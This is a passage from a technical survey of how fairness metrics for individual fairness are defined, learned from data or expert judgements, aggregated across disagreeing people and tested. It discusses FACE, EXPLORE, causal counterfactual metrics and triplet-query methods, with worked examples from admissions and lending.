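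Computer scientists call this metric labelling. Each object must receive one label from a set in which the distances between labels are known. Here the labels are the members of T and the objects are the members of S. Because collecting expert judgements is expensive, Dwork and colleagues also asked how few judgements would be enough.

The method assumes that everyone in S has a counterpart in T, and that T's distances are right for both groups. The resulting metric omits any difference that exists only within S. If two engineers both match the same finance student, the distance between them is 0, even if one has a relevant skill that nobody in T has.

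Optimal transport, the calculation behind the Earthmover distance, can replace the expert. It maps one group onto the other and matches each person with a counterpart there. For a single feature, this usually means matching people by rank. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals using Compositional Data* (2025) gives the example of a woman who is 5'4" tall, whose counterpart is a man of, say, 5'10" rather than a man of 5'4". That match is sensible for judging whether someone is tall for their sex, but poor for judging who can reach a high shelf.

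Matching by rank assumes what Friedler and colleagues called "we're all equal", and also that measurement has kept people in the right order within their group. The college whose group A applicants had unequal access to tutoring would get wrong matches, because those without tutoring rank too low within the group.

### Ignoring directions that carry protected information

Another approach starts from examples of people or things that ought to count as alike and works out which differences to ignore. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from the premise that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, and try to capture the agreement in a metric. They assume that an existing model has already turned each item x, such as a person's record or a word, into a list of numbers φ(x), called an embedding.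 Their metric has the form

d(x₁, x₂) = (φ(x₁) − φ(x₂))ᵀ Σ (φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)).

"Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data" defines the distance d between two people as a squared Mahalanobis distance, in which the matrix Σ sets the weight of each feature and each combination of features. If Σ is the identity matrix, d is the squared Euclidean distance. The square root of d obeys the triangle inequality, but d itself may not. Learning the metric means finding Σ, and the paper gives two ways to do it.

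FACE, short for "factor analysis of comparable embeddings", requires groups of items that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. It treats each embedding as the sum of three parts, one due to sensitive attributes, one due to relevant attributes and one that is noise. Within each group, the relevant part hardly varies, so subtracting the group's average leaves mostly the sensitive part. FACE finds the directions in which this remainder varies most and chooses the metric's matrix Σ so that differences along them add no distance.

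Suppose an employer deciding on promotions records two features, unbroken service and overtime, on similar scales. Among employees it considers comparable, men score 0.6 higher than women on service and 0.8 higher on overtime, because women more often take time off to care for children. The direction to ignore is w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Removing it gives Σ = I − wwᵀ, a matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). For two employees who differ by a in service and b in overtime, the square root of d is |0.8a − 0.6b|.

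| Difference in service (a) | Difference in overtime (b) | Euclidean distance | Distance after removing w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The first row is the typical gap between a comparable man and woman, and it vanishes as intended. The last row is a gap five times as large in the same direction, and it vanishes too. The calculation also doesn't depend on who the two employees are, so if both are men and one has worked much more than the other, the employer must still give them the same chance of promotion. FACE assumes that if a difference is irrelevant between the people in the examples, it is irrelevant between any two people, however large it is.

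More data can't correct badly chosen examples. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in Σ with two main parts. The first shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second stays the same however many examples there are, and depends on how much larger the sensitive variation within comparable groups is than the other variation in those groups. This part is 0.1 if the sensitive variation is 11 times as large, and 0.5 if it is only three times as large.

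EXPLORE, the other method, needs pairs that people have marked as comparable or not comparable. It assumes someone will call a pair comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^d), which is 100% at distance 0, about 54% at distance 1 and 9% at distance 3. It then chooses the Σ that makes the collected answers most probable. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend EXPLORE when people's judgements are inconsistent and FACE when there are large, clean groups of comparable items. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) learns a metric of the same form from triplet queries, which ask whether person i is more like person j or person k.

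Mukherjee and colleagues first tried their methods on word embeddings, in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. Such embeddings often link African-American names with unpleasant words, or women's names with family and men's with careers. They gave FACE 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as comparable items, since a system that screens résumés should treat all names alike. They gave EXPLORE 50,000 pairs of names marked comparable and 50,000 pairs marked not comparable, each with one positive and one negative word.

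They then ran ten standard tests of association. Three concerned harmless links, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and these remained under both metrics. Of the seven unfair links, five became statistically insignificant under EXPLORE, and five under a version of FACE that removed 50 directions. With ordinary distance, the link between race and pleasantness had a standardised effect size of 1.36 in one test. FACE reduced it to 0.33 and EXPLORE to 0.62, which was still significant. Neither method removed the link of mathematics with male words and the arts with female ones, which fell only from 1.5 to 1.16 with FACE and 1.34 with EXPLORE.

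Training on names predictably reduced biases in names, but one of the links that disappeared, between science and male words, didn't involve names. However, a statistically insignificant result doesn't mean that a bias is gone. Mukherjee and colleagues count FACE's result on the careers and family test as a success, though an effect of 0.53 remained.

Their other experiment used Adult, a data set of 48,842 people used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They gave EXPLORE pairs of people, labeled comparable if they were a man and a woman in the same income bracket and not comparable if they were from different brackets. They also removed the direction that best predicted gender, then trained a classifier to respect the resulting metric.

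| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with the EXPLORE metric |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.9% | 79.4% |
| Consistency when marital status changes | 0.848 | 0.966 |
| Consistency when gender or race changes | 0.865 | 0.987 |
| Typical gap between men and women in true positive rates | 0.179 | 0.065 |

These are large improvements for a 3.5-point loss of accuracy. But the same training method with an earlier, simpler metric had already reached 0.934, 0.984 and 0.068 on the three fairness measures, so the new metric mainly helped with marital status. The experiment's definition of similarity is more worrying. If an employer pays a woman $48,000 for work that earns a man $55,000, the two are labeled as not comparable in the data. The metric therefore uses existing pay as the standard, although unequal pay is one of the things a fairness test should examine.

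Fleisher objects that the earlier method of Yurochkin and colleagues gives up awareness of protected attributes, although he leaves open whether the method's benefits outweigh that loss. The same objection can apply here. If the comparable examples are applicants of different races with the same SAT score, the metric ignores race, and the university in Affirmative Action can no longer correct for it.

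But the outcome depends on the examples. Suppose the university presents a white applicant with 1400 and a black applicant with 1250 as comparable. Code race as 1 for black applicants and 0 for white ones, and measure the score in hundreds of points. The direction to ignore is proportional to (1, −1.5). After rescaling so that 100 points equal 0.1, the distance between two applicants is |0.15 × difference in race + 0.1 × difference in score|. This is 0 for the pair in the example and 0.15 for a black and a white applicant who both have 1400, as in the university's own metric. So the form of the metric allows corrective treatment, but only if whoever picks the examples has already decided on the correction. The extra step in the Adult experiment, which removed the direction that predicts gender, would work against a similar correction for gender.

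### Comparing people with their counterfactual selves

FACE relies on someone to find comparable people, but a causal model can construct them. A structural causal model uses one equation per feature to calculate it from its direct causes and a background term for everything else. To construct a person's counterfactual twin, we work out their background terms from their actual features, change the protected attribute, and recalculate the features that depend on it. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires a system to make the same prediction for a person and their twin. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019), a study of hospital patients, points out that this requirement implies a similarity metric under which a person is close to any twin with the same background terms.

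*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* describes a cruder version, in which the counterpart differs only in the protected attribute. This assumes that the attribute affects nothing else about a person.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, show how much the choice of causal model matters. Their example is a man whose education and income are both 1, in arbitrary units. In one model, gender affects neither feature, so his female twin also has 1 and 1. The other model codes men as 1 and women as 0, and has these equations:

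- education = gender + background term for education
- income = gender + 2 × education + background term for income

The man's features imply background terms of 0 for education and −2 for income. Changing his gender to 0 gives a twin with an education of 0 and an income of −2. The differences in education and income between the man and this twin add up to 4, but their distance under the causal metric is 0.

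Even someone who accepts the second model has to decide which effects of gender are unfair. A regulator might think that people choose their own education, and that only the direct effect of gender on income is unfair. Changing gender only in the income equation gives a twin with education 1 and income 0. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that counterfactual fairness needs a causal graph that separates direct from indirect pathways. But the graph doesn't determine which pathways are unfair.

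For people who are not twins, Ehyaei and colleagues compare the background terms of the features that are not protected. They prove that, in models where each background term is added on, every distance that meets their requirements and obeys the triangle inequality depends only on these terms. Comparing background terms avoids counting one difference several times. In their second model, raising the man's background term for education by 0.05 raises his education by 0.05 and his income by 0.10, so his features change by 0.15 in total, while his background terms change by only 0.05.

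The proof does not determine how much each background term should count. Ehyaei and colleagues interpret the terms as intrinsic talents, but the term for income covers everything that affects income apart from gender and education, including illness, luck and a bad employer. A luck egalitarian would not want all of these factors to count.

Defining the twins requires knowing which features cause which, and by what equations. Each person's background terms must also be recoverable from their features, and the usual methods assume that no hidden factor influences several features at once. Data can't supply all of this. *Causal Fair Metric* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023) gives two models that have the same causal graph and make the same predictions for every possible survey and experiment. For a person with features (1, 0, 0), where the first is the protected attribute, one model gives the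 twin (0, 0, 0) and the other gives (0, 0, N).

The models differ only in that one uses a background term U where the other uses N − U. Every value of U from 0 to N is equally likely, so swapping them leaves all frequencies the same but changes which person gets which value. If the third feature is a test score and N is 100, the twin scores 0 under one model and 100 under the other. An experiment can't show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups.

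One option is to assume that people keep their rank when their group changes, which here would favour the model that gives 0. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals using Compositional Data* describes a 2025 method that combines optimal transport with a causal graph by matching features in causal order, causes before effects. This requires fewer equations, but the matching still depends on an assumption about rank that nobody can check.

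Ehyaei and colleagues concluded in 2023 that, without the true equations, the metric has to be learned from pairs labelled with distances. In simulations based on the Adult data, a neural network trained on exact distances was right 95% of the time about whether two people were close. It was right 82% of the time when the labels marked pairs only as close or not close, and 62% of the time with triplets. All the labels came from an assumed causal model, so the results show how well a network can learn a known metric from each kind of label, not whether people could provide such labels.

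In their 2025 paper, the three researchers fitted linear causal models to Adult and to COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, and trained classifiers with the resulting metrics. Compared with ordinary training, fewer people had a close neighbour who got a different decision, and accuracy was slightly lower. But the fitted causal models determined who counted as a close neighbour, so if those models are wrong, the improvement may not be real.

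*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) compares how much a rejected applicant and their twin would each have to change to get the loan, and requires the least sufficient effort to be the same for both. Suppose a woman and her male twin are both refused, but she would need to raise her income by $10,000 and he by $5,000. The Lipschitz condition is satisfied because they have the same outcome, yet she has a reasonable complaint. This measure detects the difference in effort, but only if the causal model has identified the right twin.

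### What no dataset settles

Data can show that a score predicts repayment less accurately for women than for men, or that two candidate metrics agree about nearly every pair of people, but not whether the recorded outcome is the right standard. A bank's records show who repaid, but not who would have repaid on equal terms. Data also can't determine which effects of race or sex a metric should remove, or what someone's features would have been in another group.

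A regulator also has to choose the metric's scale, which determines how much difference in treatment each distance allows. EXPLORE fixes a scale based on how likely people are to call a pair comparable, but this is not the scale that the Lipschitz condition needs. At an EXPLORE distance of 1, slightly more than half of people's answers would be "comparable". Yet if a regulator used that distance directly as d, with total variation as the outcome distance and L equal to 1, a lender could accept one member of the pair with certainty and reject the other.

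## Asking people who is similar to whom

Dwork and colleagues left open how many questions someone would have to ask experts to recover an unknown metric within a given distortion, a limit on how far the recovered distances may differ from the true ones. The obvious procedure, asking for the distance between every two people, takes 499,500 questions for a thousand applicants. An expert who spent a minute on each would need four years of full-time work. Later researchers have looked for ways to ask fewer and easier questions.

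### Measuring from a few representatives

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, derives the metric from the similarity judgements of a person called an arbiter. The arbiter should know the field, answer honestly and have no explicit biases, but doesn't have to be able to state a rule. Ilvento uses triplet queries, which ask which of two people a third is more like, and numerical queries, which ask how far apart two people are. Few people have practice in giving consistent numerical distances, so Ilvento treats numerical queries as harder to answer and replaces most of them with triplet queries.

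The method uses the fact that individual fairness only forbids differences in treatment larger than d. A college that underestimates a distance treats the pair more alike than it has to, which may make its decisions less accurate but doesn't break the condition. The learned distances are therefore allowed to be too small, but not too large. One way to get underestimates is to choose one person r as a representative, measure everyone else's distance from r, and use the difference between d(r, x) and d(r, y) as the estimate of d(x, y). By the triangle inequality, this difference is never more than d(x, y).

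The arbiter first helps sort the applicants by their distance from r. Sorting only requires judging which of two applicants is more like r, so the arbiter can do this by answering triplet queries, just under 9,000 of them for a thousand applicants with a standard sorting program. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for the nearest and furthest applicants. If these differ by more than some tolerance, say 0.05, the program cuts the list in half and the arbiter gives distances for the ends of each half, and so on. Once the two ends of a stretch are within 0.05 of each other, everyone in it gets the distance of its nearest member. If distances run from 0 to 1, at most 19 separate stretches can span more than 0.05 at any stage, so the arbiter answers at most about 250 numerical queries instead of 999. Rounding can make the learned distance between two applicants up to 0.05 too large, but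 the college can subtract 0.05 from each one.

Comparing applicants with only one representative can miss large differences between them. In one version of Fleisher's example, Bridget and Claire are each 0.45 from the ideal applicant, Alice, and 0.30 from each other. If Alice is the only representative, the learned distance between Bridget and Claire is 0, and the college must give them the same chance of admission. Adding Bridget as a second representative recovers the distance of 0.30, because the college can use the largest of the representatives' estimates, none of which exceeds the true distance.

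Ilvento proves that the shortfall for a pair is at most twice the distance between the representative and the nearer of the two people. Random representatives therefore work well if people are tightly clustered. Suppose 5% of applicants are within 0.05 of Bridget. Sixty representatives chosen at random then have a 95% chance of including one of them, in which case Bridget's estimated distance from anyone else will be at most 0.10 too small. But sorting a thousand applicants sixty times takes about 540,000 triplet queries, more than the number of pairs of applicants. The method greatly reduces the number of difficult questions, but not necessarily the total number.

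A college would therefore want to question the arbiter about a sample of applicants and extend the answers to everyone else. Ilvento does this by training classifiers to predict whether a new applicant is within a certain distance of a representative applicant, such as 0.1 or 0.2, and combining their predictions into a rounded distance. This works only if the classifiers can learn the arbiter's judgements from the available features.

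The main results also assume that there is only one arbiter, or that all arbiters agree, and that their answers are always consistent. A more relaxed version allows limited errors in numerical answers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

### Using only triplet queries

Olson and colleagues do without numerical queries and allow for mistakes in the triplet answers. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which people err more often when the choice is close. The probability that an arbiter judges i to be more like j than like k is

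1 / (1 + e^(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k))).

If the squared distances are 1 and 3, the arbiter chooses j 88% of the time. If they are 1 and 1.2, this falls to 55%.

Perfect triplet answers can't determine a metric's scale, because doubling every distance leaves every answer the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scale can be estimated from how often the arbiter makes mistakes. If the squared distances were 2 and 6 instead of 1 and 3, the arbiter would choose j 98% of the time. But this scale, like EXPLORE's, reflects how people answer, not how much difference in treatment a regulator should allow.

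The metric is a Mahalanobis distance whose matrix K has low rank, so it depends on only a few weighted combinations of features. With 20 features and a rank of 3, K equals AAᵀ, where A is a matrix with 20 rows and 3 columns. A maps each person's features to a point with three coordinates, and the distance between two people is the straight-line distance between their points. The algorithm estimates 60 entries, compared with 210 for an unrestricted K.

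The algorithm looks for the A that makes the collected answers most probable. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes A a little in the direction that improves the fit fastest, but may not reach the right answer from a bad starting point. Olson and colleagues therefore begin with a spectral step to find a better one. For each person i, the algorithm constructs a random walk among the other people that tends to move towards those whom arbiters found less like i. The logarithm of the share of time the walk spends at each person estimates that person's squared distance from i, up to a constant. The algorithm removes the constants, then uses an eigenvector calculation (hence "spectral") to find a first version of A that fits these distances.

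Olson and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the features, this start is close enough for gradient descent to converge quickly. After T steps with n people, the error in K is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n.

The first term soon becomes negligible, and the second halves when the number of people doubles. But the theorem assumes that arbiters answer a fixed share of all possible triplet queries, which grow in number with the cube of n. It doesn't show how few answers would be enough. The experiments with invented data required more than 400,000 simulated answers for 120 people. Human arbiters taking five seconds per answer would need over 550 hours.

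For each data set, Olson and colleagues generated a random "true" metric of rank 3 and simulated the arbiters' answers from the Bradley–Terry model, so no human arbiters took part. They trained a neural network to be fair under the learned metric and then tested it under the true one. In their main test, they moved each person a short distance, as measured by the metric, in a direction that made the network's prediction worse, and divided the new error by the old one. An average ratio near 1 means that such moves raise the error only slightly. On the five data sets in the main experiment, two synthetic and three real, the average ratios under the learned and true metrics differed by 0.14% to 0.60%.

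An appendix gives results for more data sets and for the original Lipschitz condition. For the Lipschitz condition, it reports the largest ratio of outcome distance to metric distance over all pairs, which is the smallest constant L for which the network satisfies it.

| Data | Average error ratio, learned metric | Average error ratio, true metric | Smallest L, learned metric | Smallest L, true metric |
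|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Credit card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Crime in communities | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Invented, correlated features | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |

The last row is the most worrying because an auditor using the learned metric would conclude that the worst violation was about half its true size. Olson and colleagues rightly point out that a maximum over all pairs is unstable, especially when two people are so close that a tiny error in their distance changes the ratio a lot, but the Lipschitz condition must hold for every pair, including the worst-treated one. The averages near 1 are also hard to interpret, because a network that hardly reacted to any small change would score near 1 under almost any metric. Testing the network under a deliberately wrong metric would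 have helped rule this out.

The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a metric when one exists and has the assumed form. They can't show whether admissions officers share such a metric or whether their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Objecting to decisions

A regulator may find it easier to object to a decision than to compare people in the abstract. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine an overseer who recognises unfair treatment but can't state a metric. In each round, a lender sees a few applicants and assigns each a probability of getting a loan. The overseer then identifies every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between the two applicants under the unstated metric, but doesn't say by how much.

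Suppose two applicants get chances of 0.6 and 0.4. If the overseer objects, the distance between them must be less than 0.2; otherwise, it must be at least 0.2. Each response rules out some of the metrics the overseer might have in mind. It also gives information about scale, which triplet queries don't, because the overseer is judging how much difference in treatment is acceptable.

Gillen and colleagues assume that the hidden metric is a Mahalanobis distance. They prove that the number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is at most a constant times k²m² log(m/ε), where k is the number of applicants per round and m is the number of features. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of rounds. The lender's total loss compared with the best fair policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

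With five applicants a day, ten features and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 17,000 rounds, or 47 years of daily lending, before multiplying by the constant. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the applicants to cause as much trouble as possible, so an ordinary lender might do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The constraint also applies only within a round. Someone refused on Monday can't compare their treatment with that of a similar person on Tuesday, so the lender can improve its policy without being bound by its earlier mistakes.

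Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, ask less of the overseer, whom they call an auditor. In each round, the auditor names only one unfairly treated pair, if there is one. The hidden distances must be symmetric and nonnegative, but they don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality or follow any formula, and the auditor may change standards between rounds. Bechavod and colleagues argue that this is more realistic because people's judgements may not fit any metric.

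In return, the guarantee is weaker. The number of rounds with a violation can grow roughly with the square root of the total number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 rounds out of 10,000, or 1,000 out of a million. If applicants arrive at random, the lender can also average its policies over time and apply the result to new people. After 10,000 rounds, at most about 10% of random pairs would exceed the permitted gap by more than 0.1, again ignoring constants.

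This method produces a decision rule but no metric to publish. An applicant who complains can learn that the auditor did not object to similar cases, but not which differences counted or how much. A lender using the method of Gillen and colleagues could at least publish an estimated matrix.

### Naming pairs that should be treated alike

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask people how a system should treat particular pairs of individuals. For each pair, a respondent can require similar treatment, require that one of the two do at least as well as the other, or require nothing. They illustrate this with the 2018 US Open tennis final, where an umpire penalised Serena Williams for what she said to him. Another player, James Blake, wrote that he had said worse without getting a penalty, a comparison he could make without a theory of fairness.

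Requiring that one person do at least as well as another prevents the reversed rankings that the ordinary Lipschitz condition permits. Letting people require nothing is useful when they can't compare two applicants with different strengths. The answers contain no distances, so Jung and colleagues set one tolerance, γ, for all pairs. If an umpire lets Blake off 80% of the time and Williams 50%, and γ is 0.1, the gap of 0.3 exceeds the tolerance by 0.2. A second limit, η, caps the average excess over all pairs.

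These answers are harder to extend to new people than a Mahalanobis metric, which gives a distance for anyone with the same recorded features. Jung and colleagues prove that if a classifier respects the judgements about a large enough random sample of pairs, its average violation on new random pairs will be small. The classifier could still treat a particular new pair unfairly.

*FairExpand*, published in December 2025, describes a way to predict missing similarity judgements for people in a network, such as users of a social platform. The method links each pair of people known to be similar and trains a model to give linked people similar results. A second model uses these results to predict which other pairs are similar. The method then links the most likely pairs, retrains the first model and repeats the process.

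A missing link can mean either that the two people are dissimilar or that nobody has judged the pair. With few known links, the second model also tends to add links only between people who already have some. The program therefore adds a fraction of the new links at random. In tests on six networks, FairExpand improved individual fairness while keeping classification accuracy high.

The new links are guesses, though, and the random ones can require similar treatment for people who have nothing relevant in common. The predictions also depend on a model that may be unfair. If the model treats two similar people very differently, the program may be less likely to link them, even though such pairs are the most important ones to find when using a fairness method.

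### How far people agree

Asking people is more useful if their answers reflect a common standard. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a metric from people's judgements about defendants assessed by COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each of the 20 assessed the same 200 defendants, taking about 71 minutes on average. They rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to reoffend within two years, said whether they would grant bail, and rated their confidence in that decision.

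Wang and colleagues derived triplets from the risk ratings rather than asking anyone to rate similarity, so a defendant rated 2 counted as more similar to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. They trained several kinds of Mahalanobis metric on 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned metrics matched the triplets much better than straight-line distance did, but were only slightly better at predicting ratings. When the researchers made the triplets from COMPAS scores instead, a learned metric got 29% to 39% of the comparisons wrong, compared with 31% to 40% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing.

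These ratings probably do not express a view of fairness. Participants earned an extra ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did and lost ten cents for each one that didn't, which encouraged them to predict behaviour. Even so, they disagreed widely about whether to grant bail at a given level of risk. Among the defendants each had rated likely to reoffend, one participant granted bail to nobody and another to 95.6%.

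Jung and colleagues asked a more relevant question, whether the system should treat two defendants equally. They put it to 43 undergraduates, each of whom saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, and then trained a classifier to respect each student's answers. Without constraints, the classifier misclassified 32% of defendants. With a γ of 0.3, the error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points among students who had each wanted about 16 pairs treated equally. Some students' answers allowed quite accurate predictions, while others required almost random ones. Some of this variation may exist because the students saw different pairs. As Jung and colleagues acknowledge, none of the students was a defendant or otherwise affected by COMPAS.

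The largest of these studies, *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), asked 1,000 people whether a moderator should treat two similar online comments about different groups alike. Each person judged 20 of 1,500 pairs, and at least ten people judged each pair. The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose education ended with high school as for graduates. If 30% of graduates accepted it, for example, about 25% of the high school group would. Answers also differed by age and political affiliation.

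These differences between groups seem small next to the disagreement about particular pairs. For a typical pair in the study, two randomly chosen answers would differ 56% of the time. But Lerner and colleagues had picked the most contentious pairs from an earlier collection, and for a typical pair in that collection the figure was about 20%. The lower figure fits the premise of Mukherjee and colleagues that people agree about fairness more often than not, at least for comments. It is less clear whether the premise also holds for comparisons between people.

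Lerner and colleagues also asked participants to guess how the average American would answer. Participants over 67 gave the same answer for themselves and the average American 90% of the time, compared with 73% for LGBTQ+ participants. Anyone who wants a metric society can agree on has to decide whether to ask people for their own answer or for their guess at the average American's.

Recent studies of stakeholders often ask about other aspects of fairness. In *I think this is fair* (2026), Luo, Nakao and colleagues interviewed 26 people without AI expertise about a credit rating system. Participants chose which features to protect, how to measure fairness for each, and how much unfairness to accept. They considered many features that the law doesn't protect. Their thresholds varied but were stricter than those experts usually choose. In *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*,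 Hsiao, Roth and colleagues built a tool that lets people set risk thresholds and see the resulting trade-offs between fairness measures. Neither study measured how similar participants thought two people were.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, collected similarity judgements on COMPAS data, along with judgements about how large a gap in scores is acceptable. Asking about the two separately makes sense because they may need very different numbers of questions. Shah proves that, in one family of cases, a small, fixed number of answers about similarity is enough to correct a system's scores with changes at most twice as large as necessary. Getting close to the smallest possible changes requires questions about acceptable gaps, and in the worst case the number of these questions grows with the square of the number of people.

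### Combining conflicting answers

When people disagree, someone has to decide whose answers count. Jung and colleagues weight each constraint by the share of people who asked for it, so a constraint that 30 people want counts ten times as much as one that three want. The classifier can then violate some constraints as long as the weighted average violation stays below η. When they pooled all 1,432 constraints from their students, the classifier could reach its original accuracy with an average violation of about 25%. A few demanding constraints apparently caused most of the difficulty. Averaging the violations is convenient for the developer, but the constraints that are hardest to satisfy may protect the people whom the original system treated worst.

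Another option is a panel that objects when enough of its members do. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) describes a panel with an adjustable threshold for lenders who can observe repayment only from people they approved. Each auditor reports violations by their own standard, so the lender can reuse the same reports to compare different thresholds. Bechavod extends this approach in *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) to any number of auditors and a broad class of rules for combining their objections. He proves that such a panel behaves like a single auditor in each case, though not always the same one.

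Suppose five auditors would accept gaps of at most 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50 between two applicants. Under majority rule, the panel objects to any gap above 0.15, because at least three auditors do. If one objection is enough, the limit is 0.05, and if all five must object, it is 0.50. The same judgments can therefore lead to limits that differ tenfold, depending on the voting rule.

Majority rule can also produce distances that no sensible auditor would give. Consider three auditors and three applicants:

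| Pair | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 | Auditor 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| y and z | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x and z | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each auditor's distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but the majority's don't. A lender who follows the majority must in effect treat x and z alike, although two of the three auditors would accept a difference between them. Bechavod and colleagues' method can handle such a panel, but it doesn't remove this extra strictness.

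Satisfying every group at once can require much larger changes to people's scores than satisfying any one group. In an example from Shah, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Suppose one panel wants the first and second people, and the third and fourth, to be within 0.05 of each other. Another wants this for the second and third, and for the fourth and fifth. Moving each score by at most 0.10 is enough to satisfy either panel alone. But satisfying both means that each person must be within 0.05 of the next, so the highest and lowest scores can be at most 0.20 apart, and at least one score must move by 0.40 or more. Shah proves that with n people, the change needed to satisfy all the candidate standards can be up to n − 1 times the change needed to satisfy the most demanding one alone.

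Letting each community set its own standard for its own members avoids this problem, but then no standard limits how differently a system can treat people from different communities. As Shah notes, a system could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 without breaking either standard.

### Bias that arbiters share

Fleisher objects that people's judgements may be biased in the same direction, in which case asking more of them doesn't help. Suppose the right distance between a black and a white applicant is 0.05, and each of 100 arbiters makes an independent error of about 0.10. Averaging their answers reduces the typical error to about 0.01. But if racial bias leads every arbiter to add 0.15, the average will be close to 0.20 however many people the college asks. The college is then allowed to give the black applicant a chance of admission about 20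 percentage points lower than the white applicant's.

Ilvento requires arbiters to be free of explicit bias, but they may still have biases they don't know about. Researchers disagree about how much such implicit bias matters, but Fleisher points out that concealed explicit bias would distort a metric just as much. The problem remains if an auditor replaces the metric, since a biased auditor will fail to object to some unfair decisions.

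One reply is that moral reasoning requires human judgement. Fleisher accepts this, but notes that philosophers test their intuitions against principles and theories instead of simply averaging them. A college could similarly test its arbiters by showing some of them a pair of applicants and others the same pair with the races swapped. If the two groups' answers differ systematically, race is influencing them. Whether this is a fault depends on the arbiters' reasons, as Fleisher's two universities show.

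Fleisher mainly recommends combining a learned metric with group measures of fairness, which can reveal biases that appear only in the aggregate. If arbiters slightly exaggerate every distance between black and white applicants, the admission rates may look suspicious even when no single pair does. He thinks group measures are less prone to implicit bias, though not immune to it. Jung and colleagues' algorithm can impose both kinds of constraint at once. In their study, enforcing students' judgements more strictly tended to reduce the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants. This is only weak evidence that the students were unbiased, because requiring equal treatment for many pairs pushes everyone's predictions closer together.

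A bias that exaggerates the distances between people weakens their protection, and averaging the arbiters' answers preserves that bias. If a single objection is enough to block a difference in treatment, one arbiter without the bias can restore the protection for any pair they examine. But one careless or hostile arbiter can also block differences that everyone else considers fair.

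## Training and testing a model against a metric

A lender that has chosen a metric can test its model on every pair of past applicants. But the Lipschitz condition also covers future applicants, and no sample shows how the model will treat all of them. Suppose the model mistreats a group that makes up one in 10,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including nobody from that group. The model can then satisfy the condition for all 499,500 pairs in the sample and still violate it when someone from the group applies.

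### Allowing a few violations

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, weaken the condition so that a sample can support it. If h(x) is the chance that the model gives person x the favourable outcome, and x and x′ are two people drawn at random from the population, they require

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α.

Here γ is a small amount of slack added to every distance, and α is the share of pairs allowed to exceed the relaxed limit.

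Rothblum and Yona measure this share by splitting the sample into pairs so that each person appears only once, which makes the pairs independent. If a lender tests one finished model on 1,000 such pairs and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of pairs in the population violate the limit. A developer who uses the same sample to choose among many models needs more data. In Rothblum and Yona's bound, halving the permitted errors in both α and γ requires a sample with sixteen times as many people.

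An individual can lose a great deal under this guarantee. With 1,000 applicants and an α of 1%, a college may violate the limit for 4,995 pairs. For any five applicants, 4,985 pairs include at least one of them. So if all the applicants are nearly alike, the college can give five of them a 10% chance of admission and everyone else 80%, and still comply. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect single people or very small groups. It does protect, on average, any group whose share of the applicants is much larger than α, even if nobody specified the group beforehand.

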